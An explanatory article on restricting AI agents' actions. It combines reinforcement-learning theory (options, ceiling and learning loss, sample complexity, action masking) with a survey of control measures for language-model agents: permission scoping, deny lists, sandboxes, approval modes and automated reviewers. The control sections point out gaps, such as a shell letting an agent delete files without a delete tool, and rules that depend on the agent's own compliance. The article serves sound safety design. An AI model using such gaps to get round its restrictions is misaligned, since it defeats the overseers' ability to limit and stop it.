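# Does restricting what an AI agent can do trade capability for controllability?

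## What it means to restrict an agent's actions

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a video game, a building or a company's file server. Its action set, also called its repertoire, is everything it can do at a given moment. Designers usually make this set smaller than it could be. For example, they take buttons away from game-playing programs and give robots ready-made skills in place of motor commands. Companies that sell coding assistants often make the assistants ask a person before running a risky command.

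Researchers who train agents restrict their actions because they expect an agent with fewer choices to learn faster. People responsible for safety do so because they want an agent whose behaviour they can foresee and, if necessary, stop. A common assumption is that a more restricted agent is easier to control but gets less done. Whether that is true depends on what the restriction limits. The standard vocabulary for describing this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward.

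### A robot in a building

Suppose a robot has to cross a building to reach its charging dock. In this example, its state at each moment is its position and which doors are open. The robot can step north, south, east or west. These are its primitive actions, the smallest steps the environment accepts. After each action, the environment produces a new state and a reward, a number that might be 1 when the robot reaches the dock and 0 otherwise. The robot's wheels sometimes slip, so a step north usually but not always moves it one square north. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) writes the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ as $p(s' \mid s, a)$.

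A policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. A good policy is one with a high expected return, the total reward the robot collects, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a robot that reaches the dock on its tenth step gets a return of $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, and one that takes twenty steps gets about 0.14. The return therefore depends on both whether the robot arrives and how quickly.

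The available actions can differ from state to state. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses $A_s$ for the set of actions available in state $s$. A designer can limit the robot by removing actions from $A_s$. Alternatively, the designer can leave $A_s$ unchanged and alter $p$, which describes what the actions bring about. For example, if the designer locks a door, a step east no longer leads into the laboratory.

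Agents built on large language models loosely fit the same description. The state is the text in the model's context plus the condition of the computer it works on, and the actions are commands or calls to software tools. The model serves as the policy. Klissarov and colleagues describe it as receiving the goal and the current state as text and producing the next action.

### Options, and whether they come on top or instead

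An option bundles a stretch of behaviour into a single choice, so an agent can choose to cross a building rather than choose each step. Sutton and colleagues define an option by three parts: an initiation set (the states in which the option may start), a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

For the robot, the option "go to the door" could have every position in the current room as its initiation set. Its policy moves the robot one step towards the door from wherever it is. Its termination condition is 1 in the doorway and 0 everywhere else. Once the robot has chosen this option, it keeps moving until it reaches the doorway, and only then chooses again. Unlike a recorded sequence of moves, the option's policy responds to the current state, so if a wheel slips and the robot drifts sideways, its next step is still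 towards the door.

A primitive action also counts as an option, one that always lasts exactly one step. An agent can therefore choose among single steps and longer behaviours. Researchers call this hierarchical reinforcement learning when a higher-level policy makes the choices.

Options restrict an agent when they replace its primitive actions, but not when they are added to them. If the designer adds "go to the door" to the four single steps, the robot can still take every route it could before. Replacing the four steps with "go to the door" is a restriction, possibly a severe one, because a robot that can only travel from doorway to doorway can never stop at a dock in the middle of a room.

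Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, complained that the field had pursued two aims under one name. They quoted Barto and Mahadevan, who saw options as a way to enlarge the agent's choices without ruling out fine-grained control, and contrasted them with Dietterich, who wanted a hierarchy so that each part of the agent could ignore most of the states. The confusion mattered in practice because many researchers were trying to write programs that discover useful options automatically, and they had to decide whether those options should enrich the problem or shrink it. Adding options cannot lower the best result the agent could reach, but in their experiments it sometimes made learning much slower.

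### The restrictions designers use

The bluntest restriction is to remove an action in every state. For example, a robot with no reverse gear can't back into anyone. In software, this means withholding the password or key that an action requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) examines a system that works out which permissions a task needs when someone assigns it, and issues only those. The system applies least privilege, a security principle from the 1970s that a program should have only the authority its present task requires. Companies mostly assign permissions by job role instead, because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every new task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and reissue the agent's permissions each time.

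Masking is more selective because it blocks an action in some states and leaves it available in others, so the robot may step forward in a corridor but not at the top of the stairs. With language-model agents, the designer also has to decide where to put the block. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes AgentWarden, which puts it in several places. Before a session of summarising documents, AgentWarden writes the model an instruction file listing four available tools, all for reading and searching. It also adds the other tools to a deny list in the settings of the underlying agent software, and a further layer intercepts every tool call before it runs. The instruction file keeps the model from considering the other tools, and the deny list blocks them if the model calls one anyway.

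Replacing primitive actions with options also limits what an agent can do, but the loss is easier to overlook because the agent still appears able to do everything its task requires. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors. With this skill, the agent doesn't have to learn the motor control involved. But it can't open a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, because the skill doesn't include that motion and the agent no longer has the finer movements needed to build it.

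For language-model agents, the closest thing to an option list is a typed tool catalogue, which is a fixed list of functions with named, checked inputs. The agent can act only by calling these functions. An accounting agent might have one function that looks up an invoice by number and another that drafts a reply. The alternative is to give the agent a shell, a command line through which it can run arbitrary programs. Many designs fall between the two. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025 by NIST, the US standards institute, sorts agents by whether their tools can only read, can write within constraints, or can write freely, and by whether they work in a trusted or untrusted environment. A research assistant that reads the open web is read-only in an untrusted environment, while an agent that operates a whole computer can write freely in an untrusted environment.

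A catalogue can also narrow what the agent does with each function. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a designer can apply least privilege: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, which inputs the agent may pass, how much data comes back, and how much authority the agent can pass to a helper agent. Rules about inputs are powerful but hard to get right for everyone. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a product that refuses to send passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. This rule would block a customer from booking through a small specialist agency, and it could still let the agent send an airline the passport number of a customer who never wants to share it.

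A sandbox instead lets the agent issue almost any command but limits the effects. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a default mode in which the agent can edit files within one project folder and run routine commands there. The same boundary applies to any program that Codex starts. In the terms used above, the list of actions stays long but the designer changes $p$, so a command that would have altered a file elsewhere on the machine now fails.

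Requiring approval takes away an agent's right to act unasked, without limiting the action or its effects. The robot can still open the fire door, but only after a guard has said yes. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, makes the same distinction between an agent's action-space (what it is permitted to do) and its autonomy (how far it decides for itself when and how to act). It distinguishes four degrees of human involvement, ranging from a person approving every step to the agent working alone, where someone may audit the record afterwards. Who gives the approval is a separate matter. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which an automated reviewer answers the requests that would otherwise go to the user, while the sandbox around the agent stays unchanged.

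Designers combine these restrictions, and tightening one can make it reasonable to loosen another. For example, OpenAI's Codex works inside its sandbox without stopping for confirmation, and by default it asks when it needs to go beyond it. OpenAI presents the sandbox as a way to spare users frequent, trivial requests. The agent can do more without asking because the sandbox limits what its actions can affect. The number of restrictions is therefore a poor guide to how restricted an agent is.

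### Restrictions are not refusals

A chatbot that declines to explain how to pick a lock can still produce the explanation, but its developers have trained it to choose a different answer. In reinforcement learning terms, a refusal is a feature of the policy, while the restrictions above act on the action set or on what follows from an action. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division. It calls a system's capabilities and propensities intrinsic, and its means of affecting the world and authorisation to use those means extrinsic. It recommends working on the extrinsic factors now because researchers understand the intrinsic ones poorly.

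An extrinsic limit is attractive because it does not depend on the model's good behaviour. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however cleverly the agent reasons, so the argument should still hold as agents grow more capable. That is right about the credential, but the agent may be able to cause the harm the designer had in mind another way. For example, an agent with no delete function but with access to a shell can delete a file with a one-line command.

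Some controls fall between the two categories. Michael and Roesner's classification includes systems with no known enforcement, whose designers rely on the agent's best efforts to comply. An instruction such as "do not use the east door" belongs here and is more a request than a restriction. Other systems have a second AI model judge each action, so the limit is external to the agent but can still fail in the ways models do. Of the 21 proposed systems in the survey, twelve enforced their rules deterministically, either through ordinary code or by asking the user to decide.

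### Measuring capability and controllability

Capability here means how well the agent does its task with a stated amount of money, time or training, measured by return, score or the share of tasks it completes. Leaving out that amount can reverse a comparison. For example, a robot that only chooses among doors may be well ahead of a less restricted robot after a hundred practice runs but behind it after a million.

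The word "capability" needs care because IMDA also calls the action-space "capabilities". In that sense, any restriction reduces capability by definition, which leaves nothing to investigate. Similarly, if "controllable" just meant "able to do less", every restriction would improve control by definition.

ISO/IEC's 2024 technical specification, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, defines controllability as the property that allows a person or other outside controller to intervene in a system's functioning. The system must make its state visible to the controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. This account of control comes from engineering, where a controller monitors a system's output, compares it with the expected output, and corrects the system when they differ.

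That account contains four abilities, and each allows its own test:

- Predicting: how often can an observer say correctly what the agent will do next, or where it will end up?
- Checking: what share of the agent's mistakes does a reviewer catch, and how long does the review take?
- Stopping: how much more does the agent do after the order to halt, and does it halt in a safe state?
- Correcting: how often can a person undo the damage or redirect the agent, and at what expense?

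A restriction can improve one of the four without improving the others. A robot that announces "go to the door" is easier to predict than one that issues a stream of motor commands, but it is also harder to stop if it cannot break off halfway. ISO/IEC also take into account the resources that control uses and its side effects. A restriction can catch every error and still occupy a guard all day.

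### The possible answers

When capability and controllability are measured separately, a restriction can trade one for the other, improve both, or make both worse. A robot that must keep to the main corridor takes a longer route, but the staff always know where to find it. Having the robot choose among doors may improve both, if it finds its dock after fewer attempts and an observer can follow what it is doing. Requiring approval for every step may make both worse, because the robot spends its time waiting and the guard may start approving steps without checking them.

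The result may also depend on the agent's skill. A robot new to the building could do better with a short list of doors, but one that has learned every room would lose the shortcuts it had found. Tests on these two robots would therefore give opposite answers about whether the restriction reduces capability, and each answer would be correct only for the robot tested.

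## The mathematics of a smaller action set

Suppose the robot's designer takes away some of its actions and changes nothing else. Every policy the robot can still follow was open to it before, because a robot with the full action set could always have ignored the extra actions. The best of the remaining policies therefore can't beat the best of the original ones. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies the full action set allows, $\Pi_R$ the set the restricted one allows, and $V(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$, then

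$$\Pi_R \subseteq \Pi \quad \Rightarrow \quad \max_{\pi \in \Pi_R} V(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi)$$

The two sides are equal when at least one of the best policies uses only actions the designer kept. Otherwise the difference between them is the ceiling loss. The same reasoning applies when options replace primitive actions. Fruit and Lazaric (2017) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* that this limits which policies the agent can express, so the best average reward can only stay the same or fall.

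This argument assumes that the robot acts alone and that the environment stays the same whatever the designer removes. Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor and one of them has no reverse gear. The other will back out if its program takes this into account, and the robot without a reverse gear will get through sooner than it would with one. Staff might likewise unlock the laboratory for a robot without an arm but not for one that could pick things up. In both cases the restriction also changes what happens after the robot acts, so the inequality no longer applies.

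### Crossing a grid

A robot starts in the south-west corner of a room marked out as a 10 by 10 grid, and its dock is in the north-east corner, nine columns and nine rows away. If the robot can move diagonally, it covers one column and one row with each move and arrives in 9 moves. Without diagonals, it needs 18. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.9, the best return falls from $0.9^8$, about 0.43, to $0.9^{17}$, about 0.17, a ceiling loss of about 0.26.

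If the dock were at the other end of the robot's own row, the trip would take 9 moves with or without the diagonals. The designer could also remove the moves south and west, and a robot whose wheels never slip would still reach the north-east corner in 18 moves. But if the dock were in the middle of the room and the robot slid past it, the robot could never get back without those moves. Ceiling loss therefore depends on the task as well as the restriction, and the number of actions removed is a poor guide to it.

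Large action sets often contain many near-duplicates, so many actions can be removed with little loss of performance. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) presents an algorithm that picks a small subset of actions. In a continuous control task, agents trained on the subset collected nearly the same total reward as agents trained on the full set.

### Ceiling loss and learning loss

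An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't start with the best policy, and may never find it. Let $V^*$ be the best return with the full action set, $V_R^*$ the best return with the restricted one, and $V^{\pi_t}$ the return of the policy the restricted agent has learned by time $t$. Its shortfall splits into two parts:

$$V^* - V^{\pi_t} = \underbrace{(V^* - V_R^*)}_{\text{ceiling loss}} + \underbrace{(V_R^* - V^{\pi_t})}_{\text{learning loss}}$$

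Practice can reduce the learning loss but not the ceiling loss. An agent with the full action set has no ceiling loss, but it has more actions to try and may take longer to learn.

Fruit and Lazaric prove a version of this for regret, the total reward an agent has missed compared with the best policy. If $\rho^*$ is the best average reward per step with primitive actions and $\rho_R^*$ the best with options, then after $T$ steps

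$$\text{Regret}(T) = \text{Regret}_R(T) + T(\rho^* - \rho_R^*)$$

where $\text{Regret}_R$ compares the agent only with the best policy its options allow. Good learning algorithms keep this first term growing roughly with the square root of $T$. The second term grows in direct proportion to $T$, so if there is any ceiling loss at all it eventually dominates.

For example, suppose an unrestricted agent has a regret of $50\sqrt{T}$ and a restricted one has $10\sqrt{T} + 0.05T$. After 10,000 steps, the unrestricted agent has missed 5,000 units of reward and the restricted agent only 1,500. From step 160,000, the unrestricted agent does better on each new step, and at step 640,000 it catches up in total. After a million steps, the unrestricted agent has missed 50,000 units and the restricted agent 60,000. *Mix&Match* (2018) found this pattern in a three-dimensional game, where a small action set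 sped up learning but lowered the final score.

Since the restriction helps mainly at the start, designers can relax it during training. *Growing Action Spaces* (2019) begins with a severely restricted action set and widens it in stages. The agent's earlier experience remains useful because the larger set still contains every action it took. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) describes GQN, a method that does the same for the precision of motor commands. The agent might start with two settings per motor and move to three, five and then nine as its returns stop improving. According to *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024), coarse settings help with exploration and make early updates less noisy, while fine settings reduce the error that remains at the end of training.

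### The same ceiling but slower learning

A restriction can slow an agent down even if it doesn't lower the best performance the agent can reach. Fruit and Lazaric show this with a robot on a square grid that restarts at a random position each time it reaches its target. They replace its four single steps with four options, each of which moves it in one direction for a random number of steps up to a maximum $m$, and compare these with options that always move it exactly $m$ steps. By their analysis, the robot can do as well with either set as with single steps.

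The action sets differ in diameter, which is the expected travel time, by the fastest route, between the two positions that take longest to travel between. Diameter matters because a learner has to revisit places to find out about them. On a 10 by 10 grid, the diameter is 18 with single steps and at most 30 with options of random length up to three. With options of exactly three steps it can reach 180, since the robot may be one square away from a position and unable to reach it with any combination of three-step moves before the next restart.

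The random-length options can still speed up learning, because the robot makes fewer decisions and each one takes it further. The advantage grows with the size of the grid, and the best maximum length is roughly the square root of the grid's side. In simulations on a 20 by 20 grid, the robot learned worse with options that had a high maximum length than with no options.

### Counting the samples

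How large can the gain be? Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give rough formulas for an agent that must learn to reach any of several goals. They estimate its sample complexity, meaning the number of interactions with the environment it needs before its policy is, with high probability, close to the best. For a flat agent, which chooses a primitive action at every step, the formula is

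$$N_{\text{flat}} \propto \frac{S}{\epsilon^2} \times G A \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^3$$

For a hierarchical agent, which chooses an option and then learns how to carry it out, it is

$$N_{\text{hier}} \propto \frac{S}{\epsilon^2} \times \left[\, G O \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}\right)^3 + O A\, n^3 \,\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $N$ is the number of samples, and $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the formulas leave out constant factors.
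- $S$, $G$, $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of states, goals, primitive actions and options.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to look.
- $n$ is the average number of steps an option lasts.
- $\epsilon$ is the shortfall in return that the designer will tolerate.

In the hierarchical formula, the first term inside the brackets accounts for learning which option to choose, and the second accounts for learning to carry the options out. The sum builds on *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal, 2023), which derives a lower bound on the number of samples a hierarchical agent needs.

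Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and there are 100 goals, 10 primitive actions and 10 options of 10 steps each. Both formulas contain $S/\epsilon^2$, which cancels in the comparison. Without it, the flat agent needs $100 \times 10 / 0.01^3$, or $10^9$ units. For the hierarchical agent, $1 - 0.99^{10}$ is about 0.096, so choosing options takes $100 \times 10 / 0.096^3$, or about 1.14 million units. Carrying them out takes $10 \times 10 \times 10^3$, or 100,000. The total is about 1.2 million, roughly 1/800 of what the flat agent needs.

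This gain comes from making fewer decisions on the way to a goal. The number of choices at each decision is the same, since the agent picks from 10 options instead of 10 actions. The flat agent looks about 100 steps ahead and the hierarchical one about 10 options ahead, and the formula cubes that distance. Removing half of the flat agent's actions would only halve the sample count. On these formulas, removing actions and supplying ready-made skills are very different ways to speed up learning, even though both restrict the agent.

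Longer options aren't always better. If each one lasted 100 steps, choosing between them would take almost no effort, but learning to carry them out would take 100 million units of it.

The advantage also depends on keeping the list of options short. Suppose the designer can't tell in advance which behaviours the agent will need and provides an option for every possible sequence of 10 actions. That makes $10^{10}$ options and raises the total to about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$, over a million times more than the flat agent needs. With the numbers above, the two agents break even at about 8,000 options. To gain anything, the designer therefore has to leave out nearly all of the possible sequences and know which ones are safe to leave out.

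In *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026) expect most practical tasks to need far fewer options than there are sequences. An option only has to specify an outcome, such as "two metres further down", and the lower-level policy can select the movements. But they require the options to preserve any distinction that matters for control, so two destinations that call for different first moves need separate options.

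The formulas give the designer a sense of scale but shouldn't be read as forecasts. They describe the worst case for agents that store a separate entry for every state, and the constants they omit could differ between the two agents. But *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026), which analyzes programs that search for mathematical proofs, also finds that solution length is decisive. It compares the amounts of training data that suffice for a flat and a hierarchical prover. If learning improves at a similar rate in both, the ratio of the flat prover's data to the hierarchical prover's grows as a power of $L_{\text{flat}}/L_{\text{hier}}$, the ratio of their solution lengths. For example, if the hierarchical solutions are a tenth as long and the power is 2, a hundredth of the data is enough for the hierarchical prover.

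### When skills have nothing to compress

Options shorten solutions only if the same stretches of behaviour recur. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) presents a theorem based on this idea for deterministic environments in which the agent gets a reward only on reaching its goal. The designer adds skills to the primitive actions without removing any, so the best achievable performance cannot fall, but learning can suffer.

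Their measure of how hard it is to learn from experience is

$$J_{\text{learn}} = |A| \times \bar{d}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions, including skills, and $\bar{d}$ is the average length of the shortest solution. A new skill lowers $\bar{d}$ but raises $|A|$. With four actions and an average solution of 12 moves, the difficulty is 48. A fifth action that cuts the average to 9 brings the difficulty down to 45, but one that only cuts it to 10 raises it to 50. Li and colleagues use a second measure for exploration, based on the chance that random moves solve the task. They tested a combination of the two on four environments, with 32 versions of the action set in each. In most cases it correlated at about 0.7 or higher with the number of samples that standard algorithms needed.

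How far a skill can reduce $\bar{d}$ depends on the incompressibility of the solutions, which runs from 0 to 1 in environments where no sequence of actions solves two different starting states. A value near 1 means that the solutions look like random strings of moves, with no recurring pattern that a skill could capture. For fixed sequences of actions in such environments, Li and colleagues prove that

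$$\frac{J_{\text{learn}}\text{ with skills}}{J_{\text{learn}}\text{ without}} \;\ge\; \frac{|A_+| \log |A_0|}{|A_0| \log |A_+|} \times \text{incompressibility}$$

where $|A_0|$ is the number of primitive actions and $|A_+|$ the number after the designer adds skills. The 2 by 2 Rubik's cube has three primitive actions in their version and an incompressibility of 0.81. Putting these numbers in, one fixed sequence can reduce the difficulty by at most 15%. Four or more must increase it, whichever sequences the designer picks. In some environments even a single fixed sequence always makes learning from experience harder. With ten primitive actions, an incompressibility of about 0.95 is enough for this. LEMMA, a program that decides how many skills to create, chose none for the cube.

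The theorem is least favorable to fixed sequences because they can't adapt. "Right, right, right" helps only when the robot has to go exactly three squares, whereas "go right until you meet a wall" covers many distances with one skill. Skills also help more with exploration than with learning from experience, since a random choice among good skills is more likely to reach the goal. But if almost every sequence of moves already solves some starting position, and the positions that matter most are the ones random moves solve most often, adding fixed sequences always makes exploration harder.

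Li and colleagues also tried options that LOVE, a skill-learning program, had discovered, and recorded how many samples the agent needed compared with learning without them:

| Environment | Incompressibility | Samples needed with options, as a share of those without |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking (a small grid) | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
| Collecting two objects on a grid | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| 8-puzzle | 0.52 | 0.64 |
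| 2 by 2 Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The cliff-walking agent always starts in the same corner and takes the same 13 moves, so one skill can replay the whole solution. The difference between the two puzzles is well within the margin of error. The results also can't show whether options ever increased the samples needed, because the researchers recorded a ratio of 1 for any run in which options failed to help. The table does support a large gap between the two grids, where options cut the samples by a factor of thousands or more, and the two puzzles, where they cut them by about a third.

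### A proof that hierarchy can win

Most of these comparisons set one worst-case estimate against another or take the options as given. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses the harder case in which the agent learns its options and how to choose between them at the same time. This is harder because the results of the options change while the higher level is learning to choose between them. The result of choosing "go to the east door", for example, depends on how well the agent can currently do it.

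The HBPI-UCRL algorithm works in environments like a building with many similar rooms. It combines what it learns about movement in each room and keeps a running estimate of its remaining uncertainty. Uncertainty about single steps carries over into uncertainty about whole options. The algorithm stops when the total uncertainty is small enough to guarantee a good policy.

The proof requires a known division into subproblems, such as leaving a room by a particular door, and the same rules of movement in every room. It also sets two conditions for any policy that scores almost as well as the best one on a subproblem. The policy must end up in almost the same places as the best one, and it must collect almost the same reward in the overall task. Suppose the agent earns 1 for leaving by the east door and 0.99 for leaving by the west door. A policy that always goes west is nearly perfect by the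 local score, but it puts the agent on the wrong side of the building, so this subproblem breaks the first condition. In *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Drappo, Robert and colleagues make the stronger assumption that each subproblem ends in a single state that the agent is certain to reach.

Let $M$ be the number of rooms, $P$ the number of positions in a room, $A$ the number of primitive actions, $h$ the number of steps allowed for each subproblem, and $k$ the number of subproblems in an episode. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and if the designer demands a very low chance of failure, the bounds on the number of episodes are

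$$\text{flat: } \frac{M P A\, k^4 h^4}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{hierarchical: } \frac{P A\, k^4 h^6}{\epsilon^2}$$

The hierarchical bound is lower when $h^2 < M$. With five steps per subproblem, the building must have more than 25 rooms. If the total reward in an episode can't exceed 1, as when the robot earns a reward only at its final goal, the hierarchical bound is lower by a factor of $M$. Judging by the bounds, the robot would then need a hundredth as many episodes in a building with 100 rooms.

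Jonsson and colleagues tested this on grids of 4 to 324 rooms, each 3 by 3. The number of episodes the hierarchical algorithm, HBPI-UCRL, needed before stopping grew with the square root of the number of rooms. The flat algorithm's count rose much faster, and it became too slow to run at 121 rooms. On small grids the flat algorithm stopped sooner, although the hierarchical one had in practice already found a good policy but couldn't yet certify it.

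### What the options must contain

HBPI-UCRL finds a policy close to the best hierarchical policy. Jonsson and colleagues note that the best hierarchical policy is usually different from the best policy overall, and they call this a commonly accepted trade-off in the field. Their proof bounds the learning loss but not the ceiling loss. The formulas that gave 1.2 million against a billion also omit the ceiling loss, since they have no term for what the options leave out. When Fruit and Lazaric work out conditions under which options speed up learning, they avoid the problem by assuming that the options allow the best policy.

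All of the favourable comparisons therefore depend on the options containing a good enough solution. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary condition for an agent that groups similar states together and chooses among options for each group. The total loss can be kept to at most $\eta$ only if every group has at least one option whose value is within $\eta$ of the best. This condition is not sufficient, because small losses at many successive choices can add up to a large one.

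A designer can check this condition for a small grid by calculating the best policy with and without the restriction. Nobody knows the best policy for a real building, which is why the robot has to learn it. The designer therefore has to judge from experience which behaviours the robot will need, and will probably misjudge rare situations, such as a door that sticks.

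## Removing and blocking single actions

Video games are a convenient place to test a designer's guess about which actions an agent needs, because researchers can train the same agent repeatedly with different buttons and compare the scores. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this across several games. They had noticed that all the top entrants in Doom and Minecraft competitions changed their agents' controls, mostly on intuition. They studied three kinds of change:

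- Removing actions. Minecraft competitors often took away sneaking, which the task didn't need, and walking backward, because an untrained agent that presses buttons at random steps back and forth and explores very little. Some held a button down permanently instead. Agents that attacked all the time learned to gather resources more easily.
- Turning continuous controls into a few discrete ones. In place of a mouse, the agent might get "turn left" and "turn right" at a fixed speed. If the speed is too high, the agent can't aim precisely, and if it is too low, turning takes too many steps.
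- Merging button combinations into one list. Two buttons give four combinations, counting "neither", and eight give 256, so competitors usually kept only some of them.

### Doom, Obstacle Tower and Atari

The researchers first tested agents on a toy task, reaching a goal on a flat surface, with ten training runs for each set of controls. Agents that steered like a tank learned more slowly when they could also move backward and sideways. Adding actions also slowed learning when agents chose from a single merged list, but much less when they made a separate choice for each button.

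The experiments in Doom, a first-person shooter, used one easy scenario (reaching an object in a room) and two harder ones (collecting medical kits in a maze and shooting enemies). The smallest set of buttons let the agent move forward, turn left and, in the combat scenario, shoot. Larger sets added turning right, then moving backward, then stepping sideways. Over ten runs each, agents with more buttons did better in the harder scenarios. An agent that can only turn left can still face any direction, but to look slightly to the right it has to turn almost all the way round.

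Merging Doom's buttons made little difference unless the agent could press only one at a time, in which case it failed to solve even the easy scenario reliably. With continuous mouse control, agents learned only the easy scenario. The software may partly explain this, because continuous control in the toy task was the slowest option in one code library but beat the tank controls in another.

In Obstacle Tower, a platform game with randomly generated levels, every set of controls that allowed backward movement led to slower learning, although each set had only three runs.

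Kanervisto and colleagues compared the full set of 18 Atari actions with a minimal set containing only those a game uses, such as four in Breakout. They trained five agents per condition on six games, one of which uses all 18 actions and so had no minimal set. Overall, they found no clear difference. In Enduro, a racing game, agents with the full set did better than agents with the minimal one, even though the extra actions did nothing new. The best achievable score was the same with either set, so the difference must have come from learning. Perhaps the redundant actions made a randomly acting agent do something useful more often, but the experiment didn't test this.

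### Blocking an action where it is useless

The strategy game StarCraft II has hundreds of basic commands, but only some are available at any moment. For example, a player can't train marines before building a barracks. Removing the "train marine" command would make the game unplayable, so designers mask it until the barracks exists.

The agent's neural network gives each action $a$ a score $l_a$ in the current state $s$. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the mask $m_a$ is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a blocked one:

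$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m_a\, e^{l_a}}{\sum_b m_b\, e^{l_b}}$$

If four actions have equal scores and no mask is applied, each has a probability of 0.25. If the mask blocks one, its probability falls to 0 and the others rise to 0.33. Programmers do this by replacing the blocked action's score with a huge negative number. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed that the mask also changes learning. Rewarding one action normally lowers the scores of all the others, but a blocked action's score doesn't change. They proved that the resulting updates are correct for the masked policy.

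Kanervisto and colleagues tested masking unavailable commands in four StarCraft II mini-games but did not state the number of runs. Masking was crucial for learning to build marines and clearly helped with gathering minerals and gas. It made no difference to collecting mineral shards with two marines or to fighting a small enemy army. Also removing unnecessary commands raised the final score for building marines and sped up learning to gather minerals and gas. Even agents acting at random scored higher in these two games when those commands were removed.

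Across the games, removing an action that does nothing, or that mostly cancels another, does little harm and can speed up learning, while removing a useful one lowers the best performance the agent can reach. The designer can't tell from an action's name whether it is useful. For example, action sets with backward movement did worse in Obstacle Tower but better in Doom's harder scenarios.

Kanervisto and colleagues therefore recommend that designers first remove all but the necessary actions, make continuous controls discrete and avoid merging buttons. If the agent learns, the designer can add actions back by hand to improve its performance. *Growing Action Spaces* had automated a similar widening of the action space a year earlier.

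### Why masking helps

The obvious alternative to masking is to let the agent try invalid actions and penalise it. Huang and Ontañón compared the two in a small strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. On larger maps, the agent has more squares to choose from when it selects a unit, but usually only two contain a unit it can use. The table gives average returns over four runs, using the best of four penalty settings for each map:

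| Map | Chance that a random choice of unit is valid | Return with penalty | Return with mask | Return after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 by 10 | 2% | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 by 16 | 0.8% | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 by 24 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

On all but the smallest map, the agents with penalties hardly ever found a reward. Another shortcut is to give invalid actions a reward of zero. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues that agents learn badly this way because the zero reward mixes two kinds of information. Whether an action is permitted is fixed, so an agent can learn it from one attempt, but rewards vary and take many attempts to estimate.

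Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identified a further problem. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". In the corridor that action is useless, so training lowers its score there. But the network uses the same weights everywhere, so the score at the staircase falls too, before the agent has ever been there. For a simplified network with $n$ actions, they prove that

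$$\pi(\text{descend} \mid \text{staircase}) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $K$ is the total downward push that training in the corridor has passed on to the staircase. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase started at about 0.023 and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

The final scores differed much less. Masked agents collected 4% to 13% more reward in Craftax, depending on the type of network. In a simpler version of the game, the difference was at most about 3%, and one type of network did slightly worse with the mask. These results are consistent with a mask that removes only useless actions. Such a mask doesn't lower the best score an agent can reach, and an agent trained without it makes up most of the gap with enough practice.

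However, masked agents can come to depend on the mask. Without it, Huang and Ontañón's agents kept part of their performance, but the return of Zabounidis and colleagues' best masked agents in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9. One likely reason is that Huang and Ontañón masked only the choice of units, so their agents still had to learn which other choices were valid. Zabounidis and colleagues masked every invalid action, so their agents never had to learn which actions were valid.

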